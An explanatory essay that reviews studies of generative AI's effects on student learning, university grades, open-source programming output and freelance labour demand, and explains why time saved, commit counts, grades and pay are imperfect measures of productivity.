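A triple difference compares the gap between the two kinds of task where people can use AI with the same gap where they cannot. The mathematics placement tests that ALEKS provides to colleges allow this comparison, because some students take them under supervision at a testing centre and others take them unsupervised. By the eleventh quarter after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems had fallen by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests. In supervised tests, the relative change was almost exactly zero (95% interval −3.0% to +3.1%).

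Dividing one change by the other leaves the estimate at 11.6% but makes it more credible. A decline in reading skills, for example, would have affected word problems in both settings, so the division would remove its effect.

It would not remove spillovers. If AI also made unsupervised graph problems 5% quicker, the true saving on word problems would be 16%. *Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) shows that this is a general weakness of the method, using an Italian policy that gave tax credits to firms in certain industries and ports. Employment rose by 6.8% in the targeted industries and by 3.8% in other industries in the same area, so an ordinary triple difference would show a gain of only about 3%.

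They propose a model that estimates both effects, assuming that spillovers do not reach the untreated setting. The placement tests may violate this assumption. A student who relied on a chatbot throughout an algebra course still has the resulting gaps in knowledge at the testing centre. If those gaps slowed the student equally on word problems and graph problems, the relative change in supervised tests would still be zero.

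The placement tests could still help measure one spillover directly. If AI helps students with graph problems on unsupervised tests, the time spent on those problems should have fallen relative to supervised tests, especially once chatbots could read images. Rismanchian and colleagues report the gap between word and graph problems in each setting, but checking for this spillover requires the times for graph problems alone.

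## When less time means more productivity, and when it does not

If trends were parallel and spillovers were small, the ALEKS comparison shows that AI led students to finish word problems sooner. It does not show that they became more productive, because the time to solve a problem does not measure output.

### What the clock leaves out

Time to solve runs from opening a task to completing it, so it includes time when the person is doing something else. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) measures homework time from when a student retrieves an assignment to when they submit it, which includes any meal in between. If a student works for 10 minutes and is interrupted for 5, and a chatbot cuts the work to 7 minutes, the recorded time falls by 20%, from 15 minutes to 12, although working time falls by 30%. If students who use a chatbot also take fewer breaks, the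 recorded time can instead overstate the fall in working time. Rismanchian and colleagues do not explain how they treated idle time on ALEKS.

Abandoned tasks cause a different error, because they have no completion time. If eight of ten students solve a problem in 10 minutes each and the other two give up after 20, the average completion time is 10 minutes. If a chatbot then helps those two finish in 12 minutes each and the rest work as before, the average rises to 10.4 minutes, so AI seems to have slowed the students down. But the group used to spend 120 minutes on eight solutions and now spends 104 minutes on ten, so the time per solution has fallen by 31%.

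Time spent also doesn't measure quality. In the consulting experiment, people who used GPT-4 finished the brand case sooner but got it wrong more often. ALEKS coursework is partly protected against this because students must give enough correct answers to complete a topic. But the platform gives the same credit for a pasted answer as for one the student worked out, so it cannot record how much the student learned from the problem.

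### Productivity with AI and without it

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, point out that grades reflect both a student's skill and the AI's contribution when AI is available, and should reflect skill alone when it is not. In any work, AI can likewise raise a person's productivity when they use it while lowering their productivity when they don't.

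Whether saving time raises productivity depends on what the work is for. Suppose a professional translator and a student of French each translate a page in 7 minutes instead of 10, equally well. The translator's agency gets 43% more pages per hour. The student translates the page to get better at French, and if a chatbot wrote it, the student may have learned less in 7 minutes than they would have in 10, or nothing at all.

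To tell these cases apart, researchers need to see how people perform with and without AI. The ALEKS placement tests come close to allowing this comparison, because some students take them under supervision and others do not.

### The placement tests

More than 400 American colleges use ALEKS to decide which mathematics course new students should take. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 12.2 million response times on 70 problems, and a much smaller set of right and wrong answers to questions that ALEKS assigned at random.

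| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | 4.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Change in time by the 11th quarter | 0.0% | −11.6% |
| 95% interval | −3.0% to +3.1% | −16.3% to −6.5% |
| Randomly assigned answers | 6,698 | 3,223 |
| Change in the odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |
| 95% interval | −44% to −2% | about +10% to +210% |

All the changes are for word problems relative to graph problems. The paper does not report the last interval, but it follows from the reported p-value of 0.021.

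The response times are strong evidence that students used outside help. The two slopes differ by almost four standard errors, and neither group shows the earlier drift that complicates the coursework results. If students had started reading faster, or ALEKS had made its word problems easier to answer, supervised times should have fallen too. Unsupervised students could also get help from friends and answer websites, but both were available long before 2023.

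However, supervision was not random. Colleges set their own policies, and students usually take their first test unsupervised, practise on the platform and then retake it. The regressions include a constant for each problem and each quarter but not for each college, so a change in which colleges supervise their tests could affect the results. It is hard to see how this could explain the fall in times, though, because the change would have to make unsupervised students steadily quicker at word problems but not at graph problems, starting around 2023.

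### Whether students knew less

The answers come from students' second test, after they have had a chance to practise, and only from the extra questions that ALEKS picks regardless of what a student seems to know. "Randomly assigned" therefore refers only to the questions, since neither access to AI nor supervision was random.

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is less than a 25% fall in the share of answers that are correct. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students used to get 80% of word problems right, the odds were 4 to 1. A 25% fall makes them 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd equates the 25% with a drop from 80% to 60% right, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%. With the same starting point, the interval of −44% to −2% corresponds to between 69% and just under 80% right.

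The fall is also statistically fragile, with a p-value of 0.037. When the researchers shuffled the labels "susceptible" and "resistant" among all the problems, the p-value was 0.056. When they shuffled only among problems of similar difficulty, it was 0.027. The version with a single step at ChatGPT's release fits about as well as the ramp, but it gives an estimated fall of 18% with a p-value of about 0.06. With 66 problems and 22 quarters, there are fewer than five supervised answers per problem per quarter.

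The answers pass a test for parallel trends, but the test is weak because it has only ten quarters of data from before the ramp. Suppose AI had no effect, and the odds on supervised word problems had been falling by 1.8% per quarter relative to graph problems since 2020. The ramp regression would then show the published 25% fall. If the earlier quarters are about as noisy as the later ones, a test on those ten quarters would detect this drift only about one time in ten.

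Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the opposite result in unsupervised tests rules out explanations such as a new curriculum or a weaker cohort. The contrast is stronger than either result alone, since the two slopes differ by about three standard errors if the samples are independent. But students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will get more word problems right whether or not they learned less beforehand. The rise in unsupervised scores is therefore good evidence that students used AI during the test, but the evidence for lost knowledge comes only from the supervised result.

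The supervised result has other possible causes. Colleges worried about cheating may have started supervising students who would previously have taken the test at home. If those students were weaker readers, supervised scores would fall on word problems in particular. The placement data and coursework data also cover different students, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that any particular student used AI while studying and later failed a test.

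If the estimates are right, time alone can be a misleading measure of productivity. If both groups used to answer 80% of word problems correctly, unsupervised students would now answer about 88% correctly in 11.6% less time, raising their correct answers per minute by about 25%. Supervised students would answer 75% correctly in the same time as before, so their correct answers per minute would fall by about 6%, which response times alone would not show.

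### Homework and exams in China

Strömberg and colleagues had data on both homework and closed-book exams for the same 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in one county in central China. Almost none of the students used generative AI in September 2022, and about 80% did by June 2025.

The study compares people instead of types of task. For students who began using AI in a given month, the researchers calculated how their results changed from the month before, and subtracted the change among students who never began. Six to ten months after students started using AI, the effects were:

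- Time per homework assignment fell by 19 minutes, from about 64 to 45.
- Homework scores rose by 18%.
- Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%.

Measured by homework score per minute, these students became about 68% more productive (1.18 × 64 ÷ 45 = 1.68), but they had learned much less, judging by their exams. The losses took longer to appear on the high school and university entrance exams, where students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% and 18% lower, respectively.

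Comparing users with non-users brings back the problem of self-selection, because a student who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot and stop studying at the same time. The researchers reply that before adoption the two groups had almost identical exam scores that moved in parallel, and that only five students who were not using AI lost more than 20% within six months. Illness or an ordinary loss of motivation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a 20% fall is so rare and so large, at 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, that the result needs replication elsewhere.

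The adoption dates come from a June 2025 survey that asked students to recall when they first used AI. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Exam scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had reported dates that were too late. If students gave their registration date but only began using the app seriously months later, the effect would seem to build up slowly, which could explain part of the six-month build-up but not the eventual size of the loss. Some users may also have said they had never used AI, which would make the estimated loss too small.

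#### Time as a warning sign

The losses were concentrated among students who finished quickly. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes per assignment, which was faster than the fastest non-users. These students had high homework scores and low exam scores, as you would expect if the chatbot did the homework. Users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long, and better on homework. Their exam scores had been about average before they adopted AI, so they were not simply the best students.

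This suggests that AI does little harm when students put in the same amount of time. But the students chose how long to spend, and Strömberg and colleagues caution against treating the relationship as causal. Those who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot, so making the others work for 65 minutes might not help them.

The lost homework time, 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week or 5–6% of total study time, also seems too small to explain the 20% fall in exam scores. The researchers suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most other study because it makes students retrieve and apply what they know. They also think students who hand weekend homework to a chatbot probably do the same with smaller weekday assignments.

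The differences between subjects are harder to explain. Students most often reported using AI for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30–40% used it for each of the other subjects. Yet exam scores fell by 27% in the social sciences, 22% in mathematics and 17% in English. A researcher who compared subjects with high and low AI use might have concluded that AI protected learning. Chatbots may replace more of the effort in politics or geography homework, or students who stop working in one subject may also stop in others.

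### Experiments that assign AI at random

Randomised experiments avoid self-selection. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved the practice results of high school students in Turkey but lowered their later exam scores. With a second AI tutor, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, the harm essentially disappeared.

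This experiment shows that access to AI can itself improve practice performance and worsen exam performance, without any difference in motivation or supervision. The effect may differ in size for ordinary homework. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the experimental tutor already contained the practice questions, which made it easy to ask for answers right away. They think this is why the harm appeared within a single 90-minute session, while in their own data it took about six months to develop fully.

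Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use it for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

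In this experiment, AI did not reduce the total time students spent learning. Those with access spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information. Unlike students doing homework, who can stop as soon as they have the answers, they had little reason to rush, because they could not leave until at least 50 minutes into the session. This result and the Chinese one both fit the view that the harm comes from students skipping effort, and that AI can help them if they put the time it saves back into learning.

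The results also varied with how students used the chatbot. About half of the users mainly asked it to explain things, and their gains on the test lasted. About a third had it do the work for them, and the improvement in their essays disappeared once they had to write without it. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of this contrast.

### Grades in courses that AI can and cannot do

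Three studies have compared how university grades changed after ChatGPT's release in susceptible courses, where AI can do much of the graded work, and in other courses.

Hausman and colleagues studied about 37,000 students at an Israeli university. They compared susceptible courses, where at least 40% of the grade came from take-home work or presentations, with resistant courses, where at most 10% did. After the release, grades rose more in susceptible courses than in resistant ones, by about 1 point out of 100 in the first year and about 1.5 points in the second. The chance of failing fell by about 30%. When the researchers matched each susceptible course with a similar resistant one, the grade estimates fell to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, and those for the second year were no longer statistically significant. In another version, they used the exact share of susceptible work in each course.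 When they held that share fixed instead of letting it change from year to year, the second-year estimate was about 70% smaller and not statistically significant.

The researchers also looked for lost skills by comparing students who started university before and after ChatGPT's release. In second-year courses where AI could help, the later students scored 0.9 points higher. In courses where it could not, they scored 9.2 points lower, but the gap shrank to 0.5 points once the researchers adjusted for differences between courses and students, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a gain with AI is therefore much stronger than the evidence for lost skills.

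*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examined 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, with more than 500,000 grades from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov used syllabi published before ChatGPT's release to measure the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in a course with none. Few courses are at either extreme. On average, writing and coding made up 24% of a course's tasks, which corresponds to an additional increase of about 3 points.

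The increase depended on how much homework counted toward the grade. The estimate was 1.7 points and statistically insignificant where homework counted for 30% or less, and 16 points larger where it counted for more. If AI had mainly helped students understand the material, their exam results should also have improved. Chirikov therefore concludes that AI replaced students' own work. He also reports that grades did not rise significantly in courses with many oral presentations, where AI can help less. This check is weak because its 95% interval, about −12 to +24 points, includes the main estimate of 13.

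The third study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found smaller effects, and their size depends on whether the pandemic's effects on grades lasted. During 2020, grades in courses with more take-home work fell relative to other courses. If the pandemic's effects had disappeared by 2023, AI raised grades by 0.01 points on a 4-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. If they had persisted, AI raised grades by 0.07 points. Even the larger estimate is well below the 0.12 points that Chirikov found, although the difference could be due to chance. Students' earlier SAT or ACT scores also predicted grades in courses with more take-home work about as well as before, relative to other courses. That link should have weakened if chatbots had made grades in those courses much less informative about ability.

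#### Why small changes in grades can hide large ones

A course grade combines work done with AI and work done without it, so opposite effects can cancel out. If homework scores rose by 18% and exam scores fell by 20%, as in China, the overall grade would not change in a course where homework counted for 53%. It would rise if homework counted for more and fall if it counted for less. A small average effect on grades is therefore consistent with either a large loss of learning or none. Separate homework and exam marks would help distinguish these cases, but only if standards stayed the same over time. Some instructors grade on a curve, and others may have made their exams easier.

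None of the three studies records how long students worked. If students earned the same grade in half the time, their productivity with AI doubled, but grades alone would not show it. The third study has indirect evidence from course evaluations, in which students rated relative workload on a five-point scale. Assuming the pandemic's effects had faded, ratings for susceptible courses were 0.27 points lower after ChatGPT's release. Assuming those effects had persisted, the difference was only 0.03 points and statistically insignificant.

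### Efficiency or missed practice

Less time can mean real efficiency when the effort AI removes was not useful. A student who already knows how to solve a type of problem learns little from a tenth example, and handing it to a chatbot frees time for something harder. People who will always have AI at work may also care more about what they can do with it than without it. The second-year students in Israel did better in courses where AI could help, which is some evidence that early practice with the tool is useful.

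But people need skill to use AI well. Bastani and colleagues note that generative AI makes mistakes and that users must check its output. A student who never learned to turn a word problem into an equation will find it hard to notice when a chatbot has set up the wrong one. Math topics also build on each other, so skipping one exercise can make the next topic slower to learn.

Whether the time saved outweighs the loss of skill depends on how often people will need the skill without AI. Suppose a chatbot saves a student 3 minutes on each of 20 practice problems, an hour in total, but the student later needs 2 extra minutes for every similar problem without AI. After 30 such problems, the extra time equals the hour saved. A student who never has to solve another one unaided keeps the whole hour, while one about to take a calculus course with closed-book exams probably loses time overall.

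When students use chatbots mostly to get answers to schoolwork, the evidence suggests that the main effect is missed practice. The Turkish experiment shows that this can happen, and the Chinese data suggest that the effect is common and large in at least one county. The supervised ALEKS answers also support this conclusion but would not be enough to establish it on their own. The 27% fall in the time college students spent on word problems should not count as a 27% fall in the time needed to learn mathematics, because the students probably did not learn as much.

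A worker's saved time is more likely to be a real gain, because an employer or customer wants the finished product. But workers also learn by doing their jobs, and the evidence on how AI affects that learning is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which AI helped customer-support agents learn, and another in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. Time records from the first months after a company adopts AI would show only whether each group got faster or slower, not any change in what they could do without the tool.

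## Counting output: programming languages with and without AI support

Researchers who have no record of how long a task took often count what people produced instead. Software suits this approach because many people develop open-source programs on GitHub, a website that keeps a public record of every change. Anyone may read and reuse the code of these programs. Most studies count commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code, each with a short description.

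GitHub also offers a coding assistant, Copilot, which at first only suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. It originally supported only some programming languages, so researchers could treat work in those languages as AI-susceptible and work in others as AI-resistant.

### Python and R

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) compares packages written in Python, which Copilot supported, with packages written in R, which it did not. A package is a bundle of reusable code, such as a set of functions for drawing charts. Programmers use both languages heavily for data analysis. The model behind Copilot could also write R, but the researchers say R was left out for business reasons, namely licensing and customer support.

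GitHub gave a small group access to Copilot in June 2021, but *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) dates the tool's arrival to October. The paper reports that the number of people with access grew that month from fewer than 5,000 to about 100,000.

The researchers began with the 2,000 most popular Python packages and every R package in the official catalogue, and dropped those without a recent update. They then paired Python packages with R packages that had been about as active before Copilot. This produced 1,187 pairs with more than 620,000 commits. Their regression has a constant for each package and each quarter, as in the ALEKS study, but the outcome is the number of commits rather than its logarithm.

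| Extra per package and quarter | Standard regression | Only packages with data for every quarter | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, Python compared with R | +6.8 (40%) | +5.5 (32%) | +4.9 (28%) |
| Commits, Python compared with its own past | +4.6 (27%) | +4.3 (25%) | +3.4 (20%) |
| New versions released, Python compared with R | +0.09 (10%) | +0.10 (11%) | +0.12 (13%) |

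These figures come from the May 2026 version of the paper, which also compares 1,373 pairs of packages in Rust (supported) and Haskell (unsupported) and again finds an increase. An earlier version reported increases of 37% for Python and 54% for Rust.

The data end when ChatGPT appeared, because ChatGPT gave R programmers an AI assistant too. That leaves five quarters with Copilot, so the results apply to a tool that completed lines of code but could not hold a conversation or carry out a whole task.

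### How comparable the languages were

Before October 2021, commits to the Python and R packages followed parallel paths. This is less reassuring than it would be for unmatched packages, because the researchers paired packages that had similar activity in that period.

Matching can create a false effect. The Python packages were among the most popular of 2021, while the R packages came from the full catalogue. If most R packages are less active, those that match an active Python package will include some that happened to have two unusually active years. Their activity would later fall back to normal, and Python packages would appear to have gained relative to R packages.

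The regression also cannot remove the effect of an event that affects only Python. In late 2015 and early 2016, a new version of Python and Google's release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, caused a burst of activity, so Yeverechyahu and colleagues left those quarters out of their historical comparison. A similar burst in 2022 would look like an effect of Copilot. The Rust and Haskell results make this less likely, but the evidence still comes from only four languages, however many packages each contains.

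The second row of the table uses only the Python packages. It compares how their activity changed after October 2021 with how it changed at the corresponding point in 2016–2018. This assumes that, without Copilot, activity after the first pandemic year would have developed as it had four years earlier.

#### How much help R programmers had

Copilot could still write code in "unsupported" languages such as R. GitHub announced that the tool handled many languages but worked "especially well" for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go (quoted in Ye, *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, 2025). Yeverechyahu and colleagues count Rust as supported, although it is not on that list. *Demystifying Practices, Challenges and Expected Features of Using GitHub Copilot* (2023) reports that programmers often used Copilot for C# and Java, which are not on the list either.

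Batikas, who also compares Python with R, therefore describes R as less exposed rather than unexposed, and notes that this biases the estimate towards zero. The comparison can also bias the estimate upwards, because some programmers know both languages and may have moved work to Python, where Copilot was more useful. If each language starts with 100 commits and 5 move from R to Python, the ratio becomes 105 to 95. Python appears to gain 10.5% relative to R, although total output hasn't changed.

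Comparing Python with its own past gives smaller estimates than comparing it with R. This difference would arise if work had moved to Python or if matching had created part of the effect. Copilot use in R would instead have lowered the estimates from the comparison with R. But the gap between the two main estimates is little more than one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

### What a commit measures

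One programmer may save an afternoon's work as a single commit and another as ten. Even if everyone's habits stay the same, more commits can come from more people or longer hours. The quantity of interest is

output per hour = (commits × work per commit) ÷ (contributors × hours per contributor)

Suppose commits rise by 40%, but 10% more people contribute, each of them works 10% longer, and the average commit becomes 5% smaller. Output per hour rises by only 10%, since 1.40 × 0.95 ÷ (1.10 × 1.10) = 1.10. GitHub does not record hours worked, which is a serious gap in the data on volunteers, because a tool that makes programming more enjoyable may lead them to do more of it in their free time.

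Releases, which are closer to a finished product than commits are, rose by only 10%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 20%. If both main estimates are right, the average release contained about 27% more commits than before. Releases may have become more substantial, or programmers may have divided similar work into more commits.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort commits by their descriptions. Of the 6.8 extra commits per quarter, 2.3 were maintenance, such as fixing bugs, and 1.5 were code development, such as adding features. The remaining 3.0 must belong to the other categories, which include documentation, tests, automatic version updates and licence notices. Some of that work is valuable, but an automatic version update takes hardly any labour.

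#### A surprisingly large effect

A study with better data on AI use found a much smaller effect. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* combines public project data with GitHub's own records of Copilot use. Copilot raised a project's code contributions by 5.9%. The number of contributors rose by 3.4% and contributions per person by 2.1%, so more than half of the increase came from additional people. Coordination time rose by 8%, though projects still merged more contributions on time overall.

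The estimates of 5.9% and 28–40% are hard to reconcile, especially since Copilot was available only as a limited preview until June 2022. If its users had been making a quarter of all commits to the Python packages, they would have needed to make 160% more to raise the total by 40%. Their share may have been higher than a quarter, because maintainers of popular projects were among the first to get access. Yeverechyahu and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because not every contributor used Copilot. If their estimate of the effect of Copilot's availability were correct, the effect of using it would be at least as large, but matching or a trend in one language could have inflated that estimate.

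#### Maintenance or new features

Yeverechyahu and colleagues conclude that Copilot shifted open-source work towards maintenance and small improvements. They classified commits in two ways, by checking whether the code contained a new function and by using GPT-4o to categorize the commit's description. The more routine category gained more commits under both methods, but it was also larger to begin with, so the increase should be compared with the category's usual size.

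| Type of commit | Extra per quarter | Average per quarter | Extra as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a new function | 0.80 | 2.51 | 32% |
| Without a new function | 6.02 | 13.40 | 45% |
| Code development | 1.47 | 3.22 | 46% |
| Maintenance | 2.30 | 6.41 | 36% |

The percentages are approximate because the averages cover both languages and the whole period. Routine work grew faster than new development under the first classification but slower under the second.

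In the researchers' logarithmic regressions, routine work grew faster under both classifications. Under one of them, maintenance grew by 30% and code development by 21%. However, many packages have no commits of a given type in some quarters, and zero has no logarithm. The usual solution is to add 1 to every count, which reduces measured growth more in the rarer category. Doubling from 1 commit to 2 then counts as a 50% rise, while doubling from 10 to 20 counts as 91%. The evidence for a shift towards maintenance is therefore weaker than the evidence that commits increased.

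The gains grew after June 2022, when GitHub improved Copilot's model. The researchers attribute this growth to the better model. But GitHub also opened Copilot to everyone that month, for a monthly fee, and more users could have produced the same result.

### The work of reviewing

On most open-source projects, outside contributors submit code as a pull request, which experienced members check before adding it to the program. If AI makes code easier to write, these members may have more to check. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees had early access to Copilot. They compared the five languages named in GitHub's announcement with seven others, including R, C# and Java, for about a year before and after Copilot's June 2021 preview.

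Commits rose by 4.1% and pull requests by 4.3% in projects that used the supported languages. For a given number of pull requests, contributors made 2.4% more follow-up changes after submitting them, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower initial quality. Lines of code added rose by 17.7%, but this figure can mislead because it is based on the logarithm of lines plus 1, which rises by 4.6 when a project goes from no new lines in a month to 100. The estimate would be the same if one month in 28 changed in this way and nothing else did.

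The researchers also followed 1,699 individual contributors and divided them by how many commits they had made before Copilot. Among the least active quarter, commits rose by 43.5% and pull requests by 17.7%. The most active quarter, whom the researchers call core contributors, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. (The paper also gives a fall of 42.9% relative to other contributors, but the underlying coefficient of −0.357 corresponds to a fall of 30%.)

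The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the fall in commits. The researchers estimate that a core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year, on top of 166, and made 164 fewer commits, out of 976. To explain the whole fall, each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits, or six days of usual output. Reviews may have become longer, which counting them would not show, but something else probably contributed.

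Part of the pattern could come from how the researchers formed the groups. After an unusually busy or quiet year, people tend to return toward their usual level of activity, with or without AI. Comparing them with similar contributors in unsupported languages removes this effect only if it is equally strong there. The least active group probably contained few beginners, since the sample consists of people who had contributed to several Microsoft projects.

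A fall in commits does not establish the loss of productivity in the paper's title. Reviewing is also work, and a core contributor who spends more time on it may produce as much value per hour as before. The result shows why commits are a poor measure of a whole project's productivity. If 100 new contributors submit code that takes others a week to check, the measure should include that week of work.

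Other evidence on quality and reviewing is mixed. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites one study that found AI was associated with more rework and reviewing, and another that found no significant difference in how well people could later maintain the code. In the study based on GitHub's records of Copilot use, output increased less for occasional contributors than for core contributors, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found.

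*The impact of generative AI on open-source projects* (Li, 2026) compares programming languages by how well early ChatGPT could write them. In the languages it wrote well, output in existing projects did not rise after ChatGPT's release and may have fallen. Occasional contributors remained about as willing to take part, but projects accepted their code less often. People also started more high-quality projects in those languages. A study limited to projects that existed before the release would not count this new output.

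### Exposure of individual programmers

Ye gives each programmer an exposure score instead of dividing languages into two groups. In an earlier version of the paper, ChatGPT rated how much AI helps with each language on a scale from 0 to 1, with Python rated 1. A programmer's score is the average rating of the languages they used between June 2019 and June 2021, before Copilot could influence their choice, weighted by the share of their code in each. For example, someone with 60% of their code in Python and 40% in a language rated 0.5 would score 0.8.

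Ye then compares the quarter of programmers with the highest exposure scores to the rest, before and after Copilot's general release in June 2022. The sample covers contributors to the public projects of American listed companies. Programmers with high exposure became 1.16 percentage points more likely to contribute code in a given month. The gain came mainly from people who had been on GitHub longer than the median, whose coding activity rose about 9% more than that of newer members.

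Ye's explanation is that newer programmers use public code to show employers what they can do, and that code became weaker evidence of skill once AI could write it. So they put more effort into original projects, which were more novel than those led by senior programmers. If this is right, counts of code changes partly reflect what people want to be seen doing. A junior programmer could have become much faster with AI without making more commits.

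This approach does not need a language without AI support, so Ye can continue the comparison after ChatGPT's release. But the comparison group also has AI, so Ye estimates the effect of more exposure relative to less. Languages score highly because models were trained on a lot of code in them, so the score also measures popularity. If companies had moved more of their work to Python in 2022 for other reasons, Python users would also have become more active. Ye finds no difference in trend between the groups before the release, and reports that longer hours or lower quality cannot fully explain the gain.

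Ye's results for experienced programmers appear to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, but the studies use different definitions. Ye defines seniority by time on GitHub, while Xu and colleagues define core contributors by their number of commits. Someone with ten years on GitHub and two commits a month would be senior in Ye's study but probably not core in Xu and colleagues' study.

### Relying on the same packages

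AI can also change which existing code people build on. Most packages depend on others, and Batikas measures how evenly these dependencies are spread. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

where sᵢ is package *i*'s share of all dependencies. Raising *e* to the power H gives the "effective" number of packages, meaning the number of equally popular packages that would be just as diverse.

After October 2021, entropy fell by 0.030 in Python relative to R. This is a 3% fall in the effective number of packages (*e* to the power −0.030 is 0.970), or about 28 out of 961. Entropy fell by 0.055 in Rust relative to Haskell. A placebo test for October 2020 showed no effect.

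Batikas also tested the proposed cause by having models similar to Copilot's complete the line of code that loads a package. The models suggested packages from the most widely used quarter 2.33 times as often. They showed the same bias in R, but the most widely used packages gained additional dependents only in Python, where Copilot was available. This makes a general trend towards popular packages a less likely explanation.

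Commit counts cannot show a shift toward well-known packages, and such a shift could raise or lower productivity. A well-known package is often better tested and easier for a new colleague to understand. But programmers who overlook a newer package that suits the job better may write more code than they need to.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Comparing countries avoids the problem of differences between programming languages. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April. Programmers in Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT, while those in neighbouring countries kept it. Two studies used GitHub data to measure the effects and found conflicting results.

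In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced the total number of new projects, commits and pull requests by 6.4%. That is substantial for an average that includes people who didn't use ChatGPT. If 30% of programmers had been using it and the ban affected nobody else, those users' output would have fallen by about 21%. Access raised productivity most for less experienced programmers.

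Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Their main estimate uses the two working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the two after it. After the ban, less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to record any output on a given day. Experienced users' overall output hardly changed, though over a slightly longer period they resolved fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing down less experienced users with faulty code that took time to correct.

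The different periods may explain why the results conflict. A beginner who loses a chatbot halfway through a task might save the work sooner and in smaller pieces, which would raise the chance of a commit that day without any gain in productivity. Bonabi and colleagues looked at a month, which gave them a better chance of seeing whether projects slowed down but also left more time for a holiday or strike in one country to affect the figures.

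People in Italy could also get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that more of them used virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and the effect on beginners shrank after the first two days. Bonabi and colleagues argue that such workarounds did not materially affect their results. Any workarounds would make the measured effect of the ban too small.

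Comparing countries removes the effect of a new Python version, which reaches Italy and France at the same time, but not the effect of events in Italy alone. Comparing languages removes the effect of a national holiday, which affects Python and R alike, but not that of a new Python version.

The two designs also measure different changes. Copilot's users had five quarters to learn when its suggestions were worth accepting. The Italian ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release and interrupted work that people had planned to do with it, so the immediate loss could be larger or smaller than the gain from having the tool for years. A programmer who made 6% fewer commits that month may have worked more slowly or spent less time on open-source projects.

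## Counting jobs and pay: why demand is not productivity

Commit counts at least measure something people produced. Several of the best-known studies of generative AI instead measure job posts, completed jobs or pay. They use the same double difference, but their outcomes depend on how much human work buyers want and what they pay for it. A tool that makes people more productive can raise or lower both the demand for their work and their pay.

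Suppose freelancers write 1,000 articles a month. Each takes 5 hours and costs the buyer $100, so writers earn $20 an hour. AI then cuts the time to 4 hours, which raises output per hour by 25%. If writers compete on price and still accept $20 an hour, an article now costs $80. The total hours of work then depend on how many articles buyers order at the lower price.

| | Articles ordered | Hours per article | Total hours | Total pay |
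|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Buyers want slightly more articles | 1,100 | 4 | 4,400 | $88,000 |
| Buyers want many more | 1,400 | 4 | 5,600 | $112,000 |
| Buyers want many more, but write 600 themselves with a chatbot | 800 | 4 | 3,200 | $64,000 |
| Writers get no faster, and buyers write 200 themselves | 800 | 5 | 4,000 | $80,000 |

Writers' output per hour rises by 25% in each of the three middle rows, yet their total hours fall by 12% in one, rise by 12% in another and fall by 36% in the third. Hours rise only if orders grow by more than 25%, enough to make up for the time saved on each article. A researcher who counts job posts could not tell the last two rows apart, because orders fall by 20% in both, although writers became 25% more productive in one and no more productive in the other.

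Hourly pay isn't a reliable measure of productivity either. It stays at $20 in every row because buyers receive the whole gain through lower prices. If the price had stayed at $100, writers would have earned $25 an hour, and pay would have reflected the whole gain.

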